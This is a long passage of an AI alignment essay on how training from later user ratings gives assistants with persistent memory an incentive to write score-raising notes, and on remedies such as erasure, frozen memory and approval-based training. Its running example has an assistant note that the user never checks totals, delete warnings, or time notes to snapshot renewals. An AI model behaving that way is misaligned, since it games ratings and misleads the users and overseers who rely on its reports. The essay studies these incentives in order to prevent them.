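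The commenter's remark also suggests a remedy, which is for the groups to use one shared source of random numbers in the same way. In the example, both answers would then disappear together, and both oracles would answer 6.

Memory stores raise this problem whenever more than one agent uses them. Anthropic lets several agents work on the same store at once, each with its own permissions. Suppose a second assistant handles the same user's invoices and reads the note about totals. Next Friday the scheduler hides the store from the reporting assistant but not from the invoicing one. The invoicing assistant, a copy that still has its memory, then passes the note's content into the scored session by sending the message "keep the totals brief, he doesn't check them".

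A single erasure draw should cover all the agents that share a store or work for the same user, and hide their memories for the same period. Similarly, Armstrong and O'Rourke's formula allows one erasure event to cover many questions, with a reward of I_E times the sum of their scores. A shared draw is practical for agents from one developer, but it won't cover another company's assistant that reads the same inbox.

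### Whole store, one session or one note

Hiding every note removes more than the new one, so a developer may want to hide less. The scheduler could undo only this Friday's changes to the store, or hide only the new note. Both options keep the older notes, so next Friday's session looks more normal than it would with everything hidden, and its chance of a good rating is 0.55 whichever new note the assistant wrote.

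| What the scheduler hides | Chance of a good rating next Friday | Paths that stay open inside the store |
|---|---|---|
| The whole store | 0.40 | None |
| Everything this Friday's session changed | 0.55 | The changes reappear in later scored sessions |
| The new note alone | 0.55 | As above, and changes to older notes count at once |

Narrower options, such as hiding only the previous session's work, delay the reward for writing a score-raising note but don't remove it. The note is missing from next Friday's session but present in the one after. If that session also counts towards the rating, a developer who compares versions of the system by rating will again favour the version that wrote the note. To prevent this, the scheduler has to hide the note from every later scored session. The same applies to each new note, so the scheduler ends up hiding everything the assistant has ever written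 and keeping only entries that people wrote.

Hiding single notes also fails when an assistant changes its memory without adding anything. For example, it might delete an old entry that reads "the user complained about a wrong total in March". There would be no new note to hide, and next Friday's session would run without the warning. Undoing all of the session's changes would restore the entry, and hiding the whole store would make the deletion irrelevant. *Episodic memory in AI agents poses risks that should be studied* (2025) describes a related risk, that an agent that reports its own performance from memory could alter the record instead of doing better work. The paper recommends that agents should not be able to add, delete or change memories at all, which is stricter than any kind of erasure. Under that rule, someone else would have to record facts such as the client's preference for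 euros.

An agent also writes new notes based on its old ones. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) describes a feedback loop in which an agent's decisions determine what it writes and what it has written shapes its next decisions, so one bad entry can affect the store for many steps. After a few weeks of live use, the agent may have summarized the note about totals as "short, assured reports go down well", and hiding the original note would leave that summary in place.

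Ameur and colleagues measured how often plain facts survive erasure in what a model has derived from them. They planted 71 secrets, such as door codes, in long conversations while a language model wrote summaries and extracted facts, then erased the messages containing the secrets. When they encrypted each item under its own key and destroyed only the keys of the erased messages, an attacker with access to the system could still recover 67 of the 71 secrets from what the model had derived. The study concerned secrecy rather than ratings, and a door code is easier to trace than a tone of voice, but the result shows that erasing one item at a time leaves much of its content behind.

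The proposed solution is to treat everything the model had in view when it wrote an entry as a parent of that entry, and to erase an item together with all its descendants. This removed all 71 secrets. But a summary written with a hundred messages in view has a hundred parents, and erasing any one of them also erases the summary. Erasing 1 per cent of the messages removed 73.0 per cent of the derived memories when the model summarised whole sessions, but only 3.8 per cent when it wrote from windows of four messages. If an assistant rereads its old notes before writing new ones, hiding one note and its descendants may hide nearly the whole memory store.

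Even a complete record of which items were derived from which would miss some of the note's influence on the weekly report. The proof that an erased item has no influence outside its descendants assumes that incoming messages are independent. They aren't independent here, because the user's next message responds to a report that the note helped to shape, and the assistant stores that message as if it were new information.

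A developer could also choose which memories to erase by their content. *Is this machine playing?* (2026) reports on agents that explored a simulated world of blocks for 30 hours and wrote down what they learned. The world started with enough blocks for two towers, but agents could make more by throwing a rock hard enough. When the researchers removed every mention of this technique from one agent's files, its average fell from six towers to two, while its scores on three other goals didn't change. So a careful edit can remove one piece of knowledge and leave the rest working, but these researchers knew which piece to look for. A developer who could identify every score-raising note in memory could delete them all and wouldn't need a random draw.

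## Holding memory fixed while scoring later sessions

Erasure scoring rates reports that the assistant writes with an empty memory, though it normally has saved notes to read when it works for a long-time user. Frozen-memory scoring lets the assistant read a more ordinary store in the scored session, and requires only that this store be the same whichever new note the assistant wrote. For the weekly report, the simplest choice is the store as it stood before this Friday's session. Next Friday's scored report then has the same 0.55 chance of a good rating whatever the assistant saved this Friday.

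Farquhar and colleagues developed the general method, called a path-specific objective, and tested it on a small artificial world and a simulated recommendation system. Applying it to a memory store extends their framework, and the numbers for the weekly report are invented.

### Memory as a delicate state

Farquhar and colleagues divide the state of the world into a robust part, S, and a delicate part, Z. A part is delicate if it is both subtle, meaning that designers find it hard to specify a reward for it, and manipulable, meaning that a system that deliberately influences it can easily do harm. They give a person's political beliefs as an example. Few people would trust a company to specify which beliefs its users should end up with, and a system rewarded for changing those beliefs could do a lot of damage.

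A memory store is subtle because no simple rule separates good notes from score-raising ones. Even "the user never checks totals" might be a reason for an assistant to check them twice. The store is also manipulable because the assistant writes it directly.

It is safer to treat everything the assistant writes to the store as delicate. If a developer treated only some of it that way, such as the notes about the user, and left the notes about file formats in the robust part, where later scores could still reward them, the assistant could earn reward by filing a remark about the user under file formats. Farquhar and colleagues list dividing a real setting into delicate and robust parts among the main difficulties of their method, and free text is especially hard to divide.

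### Scoring a note as if memory had gone its default way

The basic idea predates the 2022 paper. In *Maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel*, Taylor (2016) formalised a suggestion by the AI researcher Chris Olah. Taylor's example is an AI that maximises a reward signal but ignores any effect its action has through the source code of the program that computes the signal, so it would have no incentive to rewrite that code. Farquhar and colleagues extend the idea to many time steps, during which the delicate and robust parts of the state keep influencing each other.

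Their objective for an action a is

U(π, Z_ā, a).

U is the return, the total reward from now on. The system takes action a now and follows the policy π afterwards. Z_ā is the course the delicate state would have taken if the system had chosen a default action ā instead. The formula therefore takes the delicate state from the case where the system did ā, and everything else from the case where it did a.

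*The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) gives an example of this sort of mixture. A lecturer decides whether to put a lecture online, which affects the students' test results both directly and by changing how many of them attend. We can ask how the students would do if the lecture stayed offline but attendance was what it would have been with the lecture online. This combination never occurs in a real classroom, but the question has a definite answer in a causal model, and that answer separates the effect of attendance from the decision's other effects.

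In the weekly report, a is the note that the assistant writes this Friday and Z is the store. Let the default action be to write nothing, and write r for this Friday's expected rating, which is the same for every note. Over the two Fridays the returns are:

| New note | Return with live memory | U(π, Z_ā, a) |
|---|---|---|
| None | r + 0.55 | r + 0.55 |
| "The client wants euros" | r + 0.70 | r + 0.55 |
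| "The user never checks totals; sound confident" | r + 0.80 | r + 0.55 |

No control incentive remains under the test from *Agent Incentives*, because swapping in the store that a different note would have produced can't change an objective that never used the actual store. In the causal diagram, Farquhar and colleagues remove every arrow into Z from the present action or any later one, and every later arrow from S into Z. The later arrows from S must also be removed because otherwise the assistant could put a sentence in this Friday's report, a later session could copy it into the store, and the action would again affect reward through memory.

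Effects that don't pass through memory still count. If writing a long note leaves the assistant less time for the report, this Friday's rating falls, and so does the objective. The report's effects on the user count too. If a very assured report makes the user a little more trusting for weeks, next Friday's rating rises even when the store is frozen, so the assistant has a reason to write assured reports, though not assured notes.

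### Three choices of frozen memory

The formula does not specify the default. Farquhar and colleagues suggest three ways to estimate Z_ā, and each has a counterpart for a memory store.

The most principled way to hold memory fixed is a policy baseline, in which designers take a policy they trust and work out how the delicate state would have evolved under it. For memory, this could mean using the notes that a simple program would have made if it recorded only what the user explicitly asked it to remember. A state baseline instead uses a rule for how the state usually changes, for instance that a store gains one entry about formatting in a typical week and loses its oldest entry. The last option is a fixed state, which for memory is the store as it stood before the current session. Erasure is also a fixed state, in which the store is empty.

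If the user asked for euros this Friday, the three choices might give these figures:

| Memory in next Friday's scored session | Chance of a good rating, whichever note the assistant wrote |
|---|---|
| What a trusted baseline writer would have left | 0.70 |
| The older notes after a typical week's changes | 0.58 |
| The store as it stood before this Friday's session | 0.55 |

The baseline writer scores highest because it would have recorded the euros. But none of the three figures depends on the assistant's own note, so all of them remove the incentive equally well. Farquhar and colleagues point out that even a poor guess at the default removes it. A poor guess only makes the score a worse estimate of how the assistant would do with a realistic memory.

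The baseline must not depend on anything that the action influences, and memory makes this condition easy to break. Suppose a trusted writer produces the baseline by summarising the transcript of this Friday's session. The assistant wrote half of that transcript, so it could put "as usual, a confident summary without totals" into the report for the writer to copy into the frozen store. A writer that reads only the user's messages is harder to exploit, although the user's later messages are partly replies to the assistant.

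The baseline must also not depend on the policy being trained, because the usual proofs that the learning algorithm settles on a good policy would no longer apply. A developer would break this condition by estimating "a typical week's changes" from the assistant's own recent notes. If the assistant began to write more notes that raise its score, the typical week would include more of them too.

The procedure for holding memory fixed is the same as for erasing it, except that the assistant reads a saved copy of the store instead of an empty one. The scheduler makes the copy before this Friday's session, and the assistant reads it in next Friday's session if the random draw selects that session.

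A scored session is harder for the assistant to recognise when its memory store is one week out of date than when the store is empty. The assistant could still recognise it if the user mentions something that last week's notes ought to contain.

For next Friday alone, this procedure measures the frozen score directly. Over several sessions, the exact objective depends on a path-specific effect that can't be identified from experimental data, because the robust state affects both the reward and the delicate state. In the weekly report example, the user's reaction to this Friday's report affects next Friday's rating, which should count, and also what the assistant records next Friday, which shouldn't. To measure the exact objective, the rating would have to reflect the user's reaction to the actual report, while the memory reflected the same user's reaction to the default report. A simulation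 can produce both reactions, but with a real user the developer has to use an approximation such as the fixed state.

### Taking the short path only when it is already open

Farquhar and colleagues show how the resulting system behaves in a small invented world. An agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path gets it there late, for a reward of 1. The short path would earn 10, but a person is standing on it, beside a river, and trying to take the path while the person is there achieves nothing. The agent can push the person into the river, which earns 0 and opens the short path.

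An ordinary agent barges and then takes the short path, for a total of 0 + 10 = 10. Suppose instead that the person's position is the delicate state, and we freeze it at its current value when scoring the agent's plans. Barging and then taking the short path is now worth 0, because the plan is scored as if the person were still on the path. The long path is worth 1, so the agent takes it.

The designers could instead have penalised barging. With a penalty of 11, the ordinary agent's behaviour is worth −1 and the other agent's is worth 1, so in this world a well-chosen penalty leads to the same behaviour as the frozen objective. Freezing removes the need to choose a penalty, which helps with a state as subtle as a memory store, where nobody would know which notes to penalise.

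If the person is already in the river, the frozen value is "in the river", the short path is worth 10, and the agent takes it. Farquhar and colleagues tested this with an agent that acted at random a tenth of the time, so it sometimes barged by accident and then used the short path. Its average reward was 1.43, compared with 1 for the version that never barged by accident. With the penalty for barging included, its average was 0.9.

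An assistant trained with frozen memory would use the notes it finds without writing new ones for the sake of later scores. If the store already contains the client's preference for euros, the assistant reads it in a scored session and earns a better rating for the report. Freezing improves on erasure, which never scores how the assistant uses its notes. But a frozen store may also contain an old note that the user never checks totals. Freezing removes the reward for writing that note but not for exploiting it, so the assistant could still learn to take less care with the sums whenever it finds such a note. To prevent this, a developer would need to clean the store before freezing it or use a rating that checks the totals.

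Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, tried path-specific objectives on two other small games and succeeded in only one. In the first game, an army that is strong nine times out of ten either defends or retreats, and an opponent who can't see its strength attacks only if it retreats. The army gets 2 points if it isn't attacked and 1 point if it defends when strong or retreats when weak. Always defending averages 2 + 0.9 = 2.9 points, while honestly retreating when weak averages 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 1 = 2.8, so an army trained in the ordinary way bluffs by defending even when weak. When the researchers cut the path from the army's move to the opponent's decision, the army learned to be honest.

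In the second game, the signaller earns something only if another player bets on what it reports. When that path was cut, every policy earned the same and the signaller learned nothing. A note to oneself is more like the second game than the first, because nearly all of its value comes through memory. Holding memory fixed, like erasing it, therefore removes the reward for honest notes as well as for notes written to raise the score.

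In the second game, Sahbane and colleagues had more success with shielding, which tests each candidate policy for deception and keeps the previous safe policy if the candidate fails. Their test tries every possible situation in the game, and no comparable test exists for free-text notes.

### When something else carries the same information

Armstrong and Gorman argue in *Counterfactual control incentives* (2021) that freezing one variable may fail to remove manipulation if another variable carries the same information. They imagine a mobile game whose matchmaking algorithm earns reward when players buy expensive items. The algorithm can match a new player against an expert with a plain longsword or an expert with a flashy, expensive mace that is no better as a weapon. Players who lose to the mace come to overrate it and buy one.

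To stop this, the designers instruct the algorithm to predict purchases as if the player's opinion of the weapons had not changed. But a player who loses to a mace also learns something about how to fight with maces. The algorithm now has to predict what players would buy if they had learned about maces but kept their original opinion, and its data include no such players. The past purchases fit two explanations equally well. If the algorithm attributes them to the changed opinion, the freeze works. If it attributes them to the new knowledge, it will keep promoting the mace as it would have without the freeze.

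More data would be of limited help, because the rare players who learn about maces without changing their opinion are likely to be unusual in other ways. Armstrong and Gorman give the example of an artist who never notices how powerful the weapons are and buys the mace for its looks. The algorithm might then plan how to treat all players based on how this one behaves.

In a comment on the post, Holtman, whose planning-based oracle was mentioned earlier, gave an example in which freezing does work. A recommender suggests five posts in a row, and the user leaves the site at the first one that doesn't appeal. Cat posts get a click half the time. The first panda post gets a click only 40 per cent of the time, but anyone who clicks it comes to love pandas and clicks every later panda post. Five panda posts therefore yield 5 × 0.4 = 2 clicks on average, and five cat posts yield about 0.97. With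 the user's opinion frozen, the recommender gives every panda post the same 40 per cent chance of a click, so it values the five at about 0.66 clicks and shows cats. Holtman still prefers to say that the method suppresses the incentive rather than removes it.

Armstrong and Gorman's objection has less force for a memory store than for a player's opinion, because a store can be reset and an opinion can't. The scheduler can give the assistant last week's store and record the rating its report gets, so the developer can produce the combination that is missing from the matchmaking algorithm's data. The objection does apply if the developer saves money by training a model to predict frozen scores from ordinary sessions. In those sessions the note always occurs together with its traces elsewhere, such as a more trusting user, so the model can't separate their effects on the rating.

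### A simulated recommender

Farquhar and colleagues also tested all three baselines on the news recommender from Krueger and colleagues' paper. The simulation has 10 types of user and 10 types of article. A small neural network picks articles, and each click earns a reward of 1. Users who click turn up more often, and users become more interested in the topics the network shows them. Population-based training copies the best recommenders every 10 steps, and these may be those that have made their users' tastes easier to predict.

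The researchers treated users' preferences as delicate and their loyalty as robust, reasoning that a service may fairly earn loyalty by being good. They froze preferences in the score that decides which recommenders get copied. For the fixed state, they used the users' original preferences. For the policy baseline, they simulated how preferences would have changed under a recommender that picks articles at random. For the state baseline, they assumed that each user's preference for their favourite topic grows slightly stronger at every step.

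Across 100 runs with different random seeds, all three versions reduced the drift in users' preferences by similar amounts, with the policy baseline reducing it slightly more than the others. Accuracy barely fell. Loyalty changed about as much as before, as the researchers intended, since they had left that incentive in place. None added more than 15 per cent to the training time.

This is useful evidence about memory because the freeze acted on selection between learners. A developer who compares two system prompts can end up choosing the one with score-raising notes through the same kind of selection. Freezing also took little work in the simulation, which stores preferences as a table of numbers that a program can overwrite instantly. It may take more work for an AI system's memory, since scoring the weekly report with memory frozen requires another report and another rating.

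Preferences still drifted under all three versions. They drifted even when the recommender picked articles at random, because the simulated users grow fonder of anything they see. An accurate recommender speeds up the drift by showing them the same topics more often, whatever its incentives.

### Harmful notes that nobody rewarded

The drift under a random policy shows that users' preferences in this simulation are not stable, and Farquhar and colleagues hold that removing an incentive is enough only when the state is stable. They compare a stable but manipulable state to a puzzle box, which opens easily under the right pressure in the right places but stays shut if someone fumbles with it or even uses it as a mallet. Removing a control incentive protects a state like this, but does little for one that changes easily even when nobody is trying to change it.

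Krueger and colleagues distinguish a system with no incentive to change people's preferences from one with an incentive to keep them as they are. They often prefer the first, because preferences should be free to change in response to good arguments. For the same reason, a developer wouldn't want an assistant that tries to keep its memory store unchanged. But an assistant that is indifferent to how its notes affect later scores also has no reason to avoid harmful notes.

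The researchers who had defined control incentives replied to Armstrong and Gorman's post. They accepted that side effects can remain and said they had added "instrumental" to the name to make this clearer. Armstrong answered that the danger was greater than the term "side effect" suggests, because a system may learn to behave exactly as if it were manipulating the variable on purpose.

*Memory Reward Inflation in Self-Improving LLM Agents* (Asadolahi, Amini and colleagues, 2026) gives some reason to doubt that memory stores are stable. The paper studies agents that improve only through memory, with no change to the model's weights. After each task, the agent grades its own answer and saves the task, the answer and the grade. When a similar task comes up, it retrieves the saved answers and treats the highly graded ones as good examples.

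The grades turned out to be too generous. On factual questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 marked 31 per cent of its own wrong answers as correct, GPT-5.4 marked 41 per cent and GPT-5.4-mini 54 per cent. (The method of establishing the right answers differed between the models, so these figures don't rank them.)

An inflated grade does more harm in a memory store than in a one-off test, because the agent reads it again. Asadolahi and colleagues define a note's influence as the probability that the agent retrieves it multiplied by the agent's trust in it. If retrieval favours high grades, the agent retrieves a wrong note with an inflated grade more often. If retrieval depends only on similarity to the task, the agent retrieves the note no more often but relies on it more. Either way, wrong notes lead to new wrong answers, some of which receive good grades and are added to the store.

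They describe this loop with a short formula. Let p be the share of trusted notes that are wrong, and e = e₀ + κp the agent's error rate, which rises with p. If the agent approves a fraction ℓ of its wrong answers and a fraction s of its right ones, the share of wrong answers among newly trusted notes is

eℓ / (eℓ + (1 − e)s).

The store settles where this share equals p. On BIRD, a benchmark of 1,534 questions that an agent answers by writing database queries, the measured values were e₀ = 0.32, κ = 0.38, ℓ = 0.76 and s = 0.90. Without any feedback (κ = 0), 28 per cent of the trusted notes would be wrong. With feedback, the formula gives 45 per cent, and the actual figure was 42 per cent. The parameters came from the same runs as the result, so the match is stronger evidence that the account is consistent than that it can predict results.

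Agents still scored better with the store than without it. Agents without memory answered 52.4 per cent of the questions correctly, and agents with self-graded memory answered 54.0 per cent correctly. When the researchers lowered the grades of suspicious notes, such as those whose query had crashed or returned nothing, accuracy rose to 56.9 per cent. These are averages over only two orderings of the questions.

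These experiments involved no training, so freezing the training score could not have prevented the damage. The notes were also honest mistakes, not attempts to please a rater. But the same loop could affect the weekly report. Even an assistant with no incentive to write notes that raise its score might save a confident report without totals as an example of good work, reuse it the next week, and save the result as another example. Frozen scoring would not stop this, because it changes which sessions count towards training, not what happens in live memory.

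Someone therefore has to check the live store separately, and using a stronger model may not be enough. In Asadolahi and colleagues' factual-question experiment, the correlation between the stored grades and the truth was initially 0.22. Regrading with GPT-5.4 raised it only to 0.32, because the two models tended to be wrong about the same answers. A checker that looked up outside evidence raised it to 0.81.

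### Renewing the snapshot

A frozen store has to be updated eventually, because the user's projects change and the old copy becomes outdated. If the scheduler takes a new snapshot of the live store after every K sessions and uses it to score the next K, each snapshot will include every note the assistant has written since the last one, so those notes will begin to affect scores.

How much of the incentive returns depends on when the assistant wrote the note. Take a note from session j of a block of K sessions. It first counts in session K + 1, which is K + 1 − j sessions later. If training discounts each later session by a factor γ, and the score-raising note keeps its advantage of 0.10 over the honest one in every session that counts, its total advantage is

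0.10 × (γ^(K+1−j) + γ^(K+2−j) + …) = 0.10 × γ^(K+1−j) / (1 − γ).

With live memory, the note would start to count in the next session, for a total of 0.10 × γ / (1 − γ). The snapshot therefore leaves a fraction γ^(K−j) of the original incentive. With K = 10 and γ = 0.9, that fraction is 39 per cent for a note from the first session of the block and 100 per cent for a note from the last, because the snapshot is renewed before the next score. An assistant that could tell when renewals happen would do best to save its score-raising notes for the session just before a renewal.

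A developer who compares system prompts doesn't usually discount anything. Over twenty weeks, with the snapshot renewed once, halfway through, the prompt that produces the note about totals would score 0.55 for the first ten weeks and 0.80 for the next ten. The prompt that produces the note about euros would score 0.55 and then 0.70. The averages are 0.675 and 0.625, so the snapshot roughly halves the gap, but the developer still picks the wrong prompt.

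The developer can renew a snapshot without this leak in several ways. One is to credit each score only to choices made since the last renewal. The frozen store contains no notes from those choices, and earlier notes no longer get credit. To compare two prompts fairly, the developer can start both from the same snapshot and stop before the next renewal, so that neither prompt's notes reach a scored session. The developer can also update the snapshot with notes from a trusted baseline writer instead of the assistant's own.

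Farquhar and colleagues' fixed state avoids the leak differently, by using a new reference point for every decision. A note from session 1 is always judged with the store from before session 1, and a note from session 4 with the store from before session 4. Giving both notes credit from session 5 requires running that session twice, and the number of reruns grows with the number of notes.

Context swapping, which Krueger and colleagues proposed as a remedy, has a weakness similar to that of a renewed snapshot. When N learners rotate through N copies of the environment, one step at a time, each returns to its original copy after N steps. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that swapping weakens the control incentive without removing it. They also note that the copies drift apart as the learners act on them, whereas a proper baseline would start from the present state at each decision. In their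 recommender experiment, swapping slowed learning at first and so reduced the drift in preferences. Later it made the recommenders more accurate, and preferences drifted more overall.

For memory, context swapping would rotate ten assistants among ten users, so that each assistant reads notes another one wrote and returns to its own notes after ten weeks. This could work only if the ten were separately trained models. Developers usually serve many users from a single set of weights, so the same model would write the note and benefit from it, and rotation would change nothing. Frozen memory avoids this problem because the note doesn't raise any assistant's score.

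## How notes are trained once later scores no longer reach them

Severing notes from later scores removes the reward for useful notes as well as manipulative ones, because almost all of a note's value lies in later sessions.

Training would even discourage notes slightly, because writing them takes time. Suppose the time spent on the note about euros lowers the chance of a good rating this Friday by 0.01. With live memory, a gain of 0.15 next Friday would outweigh that loss. Freezing the memory removes the gain, so training would slowly teach the assistant to stop taking notes. A penalty on the size of the store, which several memory-training methods use to prevent hoarding, would also discourage note-taking.

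### Memory rewarded only for the present

The same difficulty comes up in *Safeguarding LLM Agents against Long-Horizon Threats via Shadow Memory* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), which describes a guard for AI agents. Before the agent takes an action, a memory manager updates a short record of anything suspicious so far, and a judge reads the record and approves or rejects the action. The record matters because some attacks consist of steps that each look innocent. In one example, the agent finds a confidential document, looks up an outside contact, and tries to email the document to that contact.

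The simplest way to train the manager would be to reward each update if the judge's next decision is correct. Wang and colleagues argue that this gives no signal about an update's effect on later decisions, so the manager learns to discard facts that don't matter yet. They use this reward for the update at turn t instead:

R(mₜ) = Σₖ γ^(k−t) · (1 if decision k is correct, otherwise 0),

where k runs from t to the end of the task. Setting γ to 0 leaves only the present decision.

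The argument is logically sound, but their experiments give it limited support. Attacks built from innocent-looking steps succeeded 8.3 per cent of the time when γ was 0.25 or 0.5, and 12.5 per cent when it was 0. The attack rates in the main comparison are all consistent with a test set of 24 attacks, which would make the difference one attack. When γ was 0.99, which gives distant decisions almost full weight, 16.7 per cent succeeded, more than when those decisions were ignored. In a second evaluation, where the attacker hid instructions in web pages and other material that the agent read, a search over settings chose a γ of 0 for the final system, so the predicted loss did not appear.

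Severing would probably harm the weekly-report assistant more than the guard. The guard's judge reads the record immediately after each update, so a useful entry can earn reward at once, and an entry that helps now will often help later too. The assistant doesn't read its note again until next Friday. *Memory as a Controlled Process* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a case closer to the assistant's. Its controller decides when an agent should retrieve, merge or delete memories, and learns from whether the present task succeeds. Merging duplicate entries today may help with the next ten tasks, but Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that the controller gets no credit for that.

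If later scores no longer train the notes, the developer needs another way to reward good notes, and that method must not bring back the reward for manipulative ones.

### Approval when the assistant writes the note

A judge, either a person or another model, could score each note for likely usefulness as soon as the assistant writes it. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) proposed the general method in *MONA*, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Training credits an action only with the reward for that step, so the learner doesn't optimise for anything that happens afterwards. That reward includes approval from an overseer, who considers how the action is likely to turn out.

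One of the *MONA* experiments has a setup that closely resembles writing a note to a later session. A language model first wrote tests for a programming task and then wrote code, which earned reward for passing the tests. Ordinary reinforcement learning also credited the first step with the reward from the second, and the model learned to write tests that were easy to pass. When the first step was rewarded only with an overseer's approval, the model did not learn to do this.

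For the weekly report, scoring notes by approval removes the path from the note to next Friday's rating, so the assistant has no control incentive over its store. It can still gain by influencing the judge. A note that sounds sensible will earn approval even if it is useless, and the judge may see nothing wrong with a true remark about the user's habits.

The developer should ask the judge whether a note will make the report better, or whether the user would want the assistant to keep it, rather than what rating next Friday's report will get. An accurate judge asked to predict the rating would answer 0.70 for the note about euros and 0.80 for the note about totals, and training on those answers would favour the same note as training on the ratings themselves. For the same reason, the developer shouldn't choose between judges by how well their approvals predict later ratings, since that would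 gradually turn approval into a forecast of the rating.

Even a judge who only forecasts ratings offers some protection, because approval can reward only effects the judge foresees. Suppose the assistant's notes happen to include a string of odd abbreviations that makes its later sessions flatter the user. Training on later ratings would reinforce the string even if no one understood it. A judge who can't see what the string is for will give it a low score, but will also give low scores to good notes whose use isn't obvious.

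A note might also affect the approval process, for instance if the judge consults the store before scoring. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar et al., 2020) addresses this type of problem by requesting approval for a different action from the one the system takes. With notes, the assistant would draw two notes, a and b, independently from the same policy π. Note a goes into the store, and the judge scores note b, which makes b more or less likely in future.

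To see why this helps, let A(b) be the approval that b deserves and c(a) the amount by which the stored note a inflates the judge's scores. The average update is

𝔼[∇ log π(b) · (A(b) + c(a))] = 𝔼[∇ log π(b) · A(b)] + 𝔼[∇ log π(b)] · 𝔼[c(a)].

The last term is zero because 𝔼[∇ log π(b)] is the gradient of a sum of probabilities that always equals one. If the judge had scored the stored note, a would have received credit for c(a). The inflation may also depend on which note the judge is reading. For example, a stored note could contain the claim that the reviewer has already approved everything about tone. The judge's mistakes about tone would then affect training, but the stored note would still get no credit for causing them. Decoupling suits notes better than most actions, because b is only a few more words of text and never has to enter the store.

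### Learning from another model's notes

Imitation doesn't need a later score either. In *MemBuilder*, Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a small, 4-billion-parameter model to maintain four kinds of memory: a user profile, dated events, facts and routines. The model first learned to copy 9,600 examples of memory-writing by a much stronger model, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, and then went through reinforcement learning on questions about the stored memories.

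They tested the resulting memories on LoCoMo, a benchmark of questions about long conversations. With a fixed model answering the questions, accuracy was 68.07 per cent before any training, 81.74 per cent after imitation and 84.23 per cent after both stages. On LongMemEval, the benchmark that supplied the training conversations, the figures were 56.00, 84.25 and 85.75 per cent. Imitation accounted for most of the improvement on both benchmarks, so a developer who stops later scores from reaching the notes and trains them only by imitation might lose fairly little accuracy, at least when the memory is used to recall facts.

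*Hy-Memory-30B-A3B* (Fei, Kang and colleagues, 2026) uses a method between imitation and approval. The student model writes its own notes, and a stronger teacher model computes the probability it would have assigned to each token (roughly, each word) the student chose. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. The student then starts the next piece of conversation from the store it wrote, including any mistakes, so it also learns to work with its own notes.

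With both methods, the student can gain only by resembling the teacher. That is reassuring if the teacher writes good notes. But if the teacher had learned from user ratings to write notes about what the user doesn't check, the student would learn the same habit, even though its own training never involved ratings.

### Fixed questions with known answers

The second stage of training in *MemBuilder* rewards notes for their usefulness without asking a user. Before training, a strong model reads each recorded session and writes five questions about it, with answers. During training, the memory-writing model produces eight alternative updates of the store for each session. A separate model answers the five questions using each version, and a language model judges its answers against the prepared ones. The share of correct answers is the main part of the reward. Shen and colleagues had people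 check 100 of the 12,000 question-and-answer pairs, and 92 per cent of the answers were factually correct.

Suppose one of the five questions about this Friday's session is "Which currency does the client want?", and the older notes are enough to answer two of the other four. The store would then score 0.4 with no new note, 0.6 with the note about euros and 0.4 with the note about totals, which reverses the order of the two notes.

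Fixed questions technically leave the control incentive in place, because the note still affects the reward through the store, as the developer intends. But they take the user's reaction out of the reward. The right answer was "euros" before the assistant wrote anything, and no note can change it. A rating is a person's response to a whole report, so the assistant can raise it by doing better work, but also by sounding confident, flattering the user or leaving out unwelcome news.

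The memory-writing model could still cheat, for example by writing a note that tells the answering model to list every currency mentioned in the conversation. A lenient judge might accept the list. Fei and colleagues, who also use prepared questions after the distillation stage, limit this by separating three roles. The memory-writing model isn't given the questions while it writes, the answering model isn't given the reference answers, and the judge isn't given the stored memory, so a note can affect the judgment only through the answer. The answering model and the judge also stay fixed during training, as the answering model did in *Mem-α*.

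A system could also do well by storing everything, and both projects penalise this. The penalty has to be set carefully, because a fact that no question covers earns no reward but still adds to the penalty by taking up space.

The choice of questions matters more here. "Does the user check the totals?" is a fair question about the conversation, but training on it would reward half of the score-raising note. A developer who doesn't want the assistant to keep such facts has to leave them out of the questions, and so has to decide in advance which facts about a person an assistant should remember. Some good notes are also hard to turn into questions. The note "Draft the summary last, once the figures are final" may improve every report, but someone has to think of testing for it.

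Fixed questions also have the practical advantage of providing a prompt reward. Fei and colleagues point out that an early note may matter only when a much later question asks about it, and that a single score for a long history rewards irrelevant notes and penalises good ones that accompany a bad one. Their questions about each stretch of conversation, usually about ten exchanges, cover only what was new in that stretch. Shen and colleagues tested sparser feedback and found that when only one session in eight received a question reward, accuracy on LoCoMo fell to 80.92 per cent, slightly below the result of imitation alone.

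A memory trained with fixed questions must still grow from one batch of sessions to the next without new rewards going to old notes. Fei and colleagues start eight attempts from identical copies of the store, compare their scores, and pass the best resulting store on to the next batch. Since all eight attempts share the older notes, the differences between their scores come only from notes written in the current batch. The same method stops later scores from leaking to older notes when a snapshot is renewed. Their trained model, which needed no user ratings, averaged 55.49 per cent on samples of the benchmarks across four memory systems, against 54.62 per cent for Claude Opus 5. Neither project looked for manipulative notes.

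### Why a difference score does not sever

It may seem that a developer could keep user ratings and simply credit each note with the difference it makes. Let L(a) be the expected later score with note a in live memory, and B the expected score with frozen memory, which doesn't contain the note. The difference score is

D(a) = L(a) − B.

With the invented figures for the weekly report, and the store as it stood before this Friday as the frozen memory, it looks like this:

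| New note | L(a) | B | D(a) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0 |
| "The client wants euros" | 0.70 | 0.55 | +0.15 |
| "The user never checks totals; sound confident" | 0.80 | 0.55 | +0.25 |

The score-raising note still leads by 0.10. Subtracting the erased score of 0.40 instead would give 0.30 and 0.40, and the same lead. The effect on training is also the same in general. If the assistant writes note a with probability π(a), the average update points in the direction

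∇ Σₐ π(a) · (L(a) − B) = ∇ Σₐ π(a) · L(a) − B · ∇ Σₐ π(a) = ∇ Σₐ π(a) · L(a),

because the probabilities add up to one. B has disappeared, and what remains is the gradient for training on the raw later score. Frozen scoring severs because it uses B alone. A difference score puts L(a) back, and B becomes what reinforcement learning calls a baseline, a number that can make training less noisy without changing what it favours.

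The control incentive over the store also remains, because swapping in the honest note's store would lower the expected difference score from 0.25 to 0.15.

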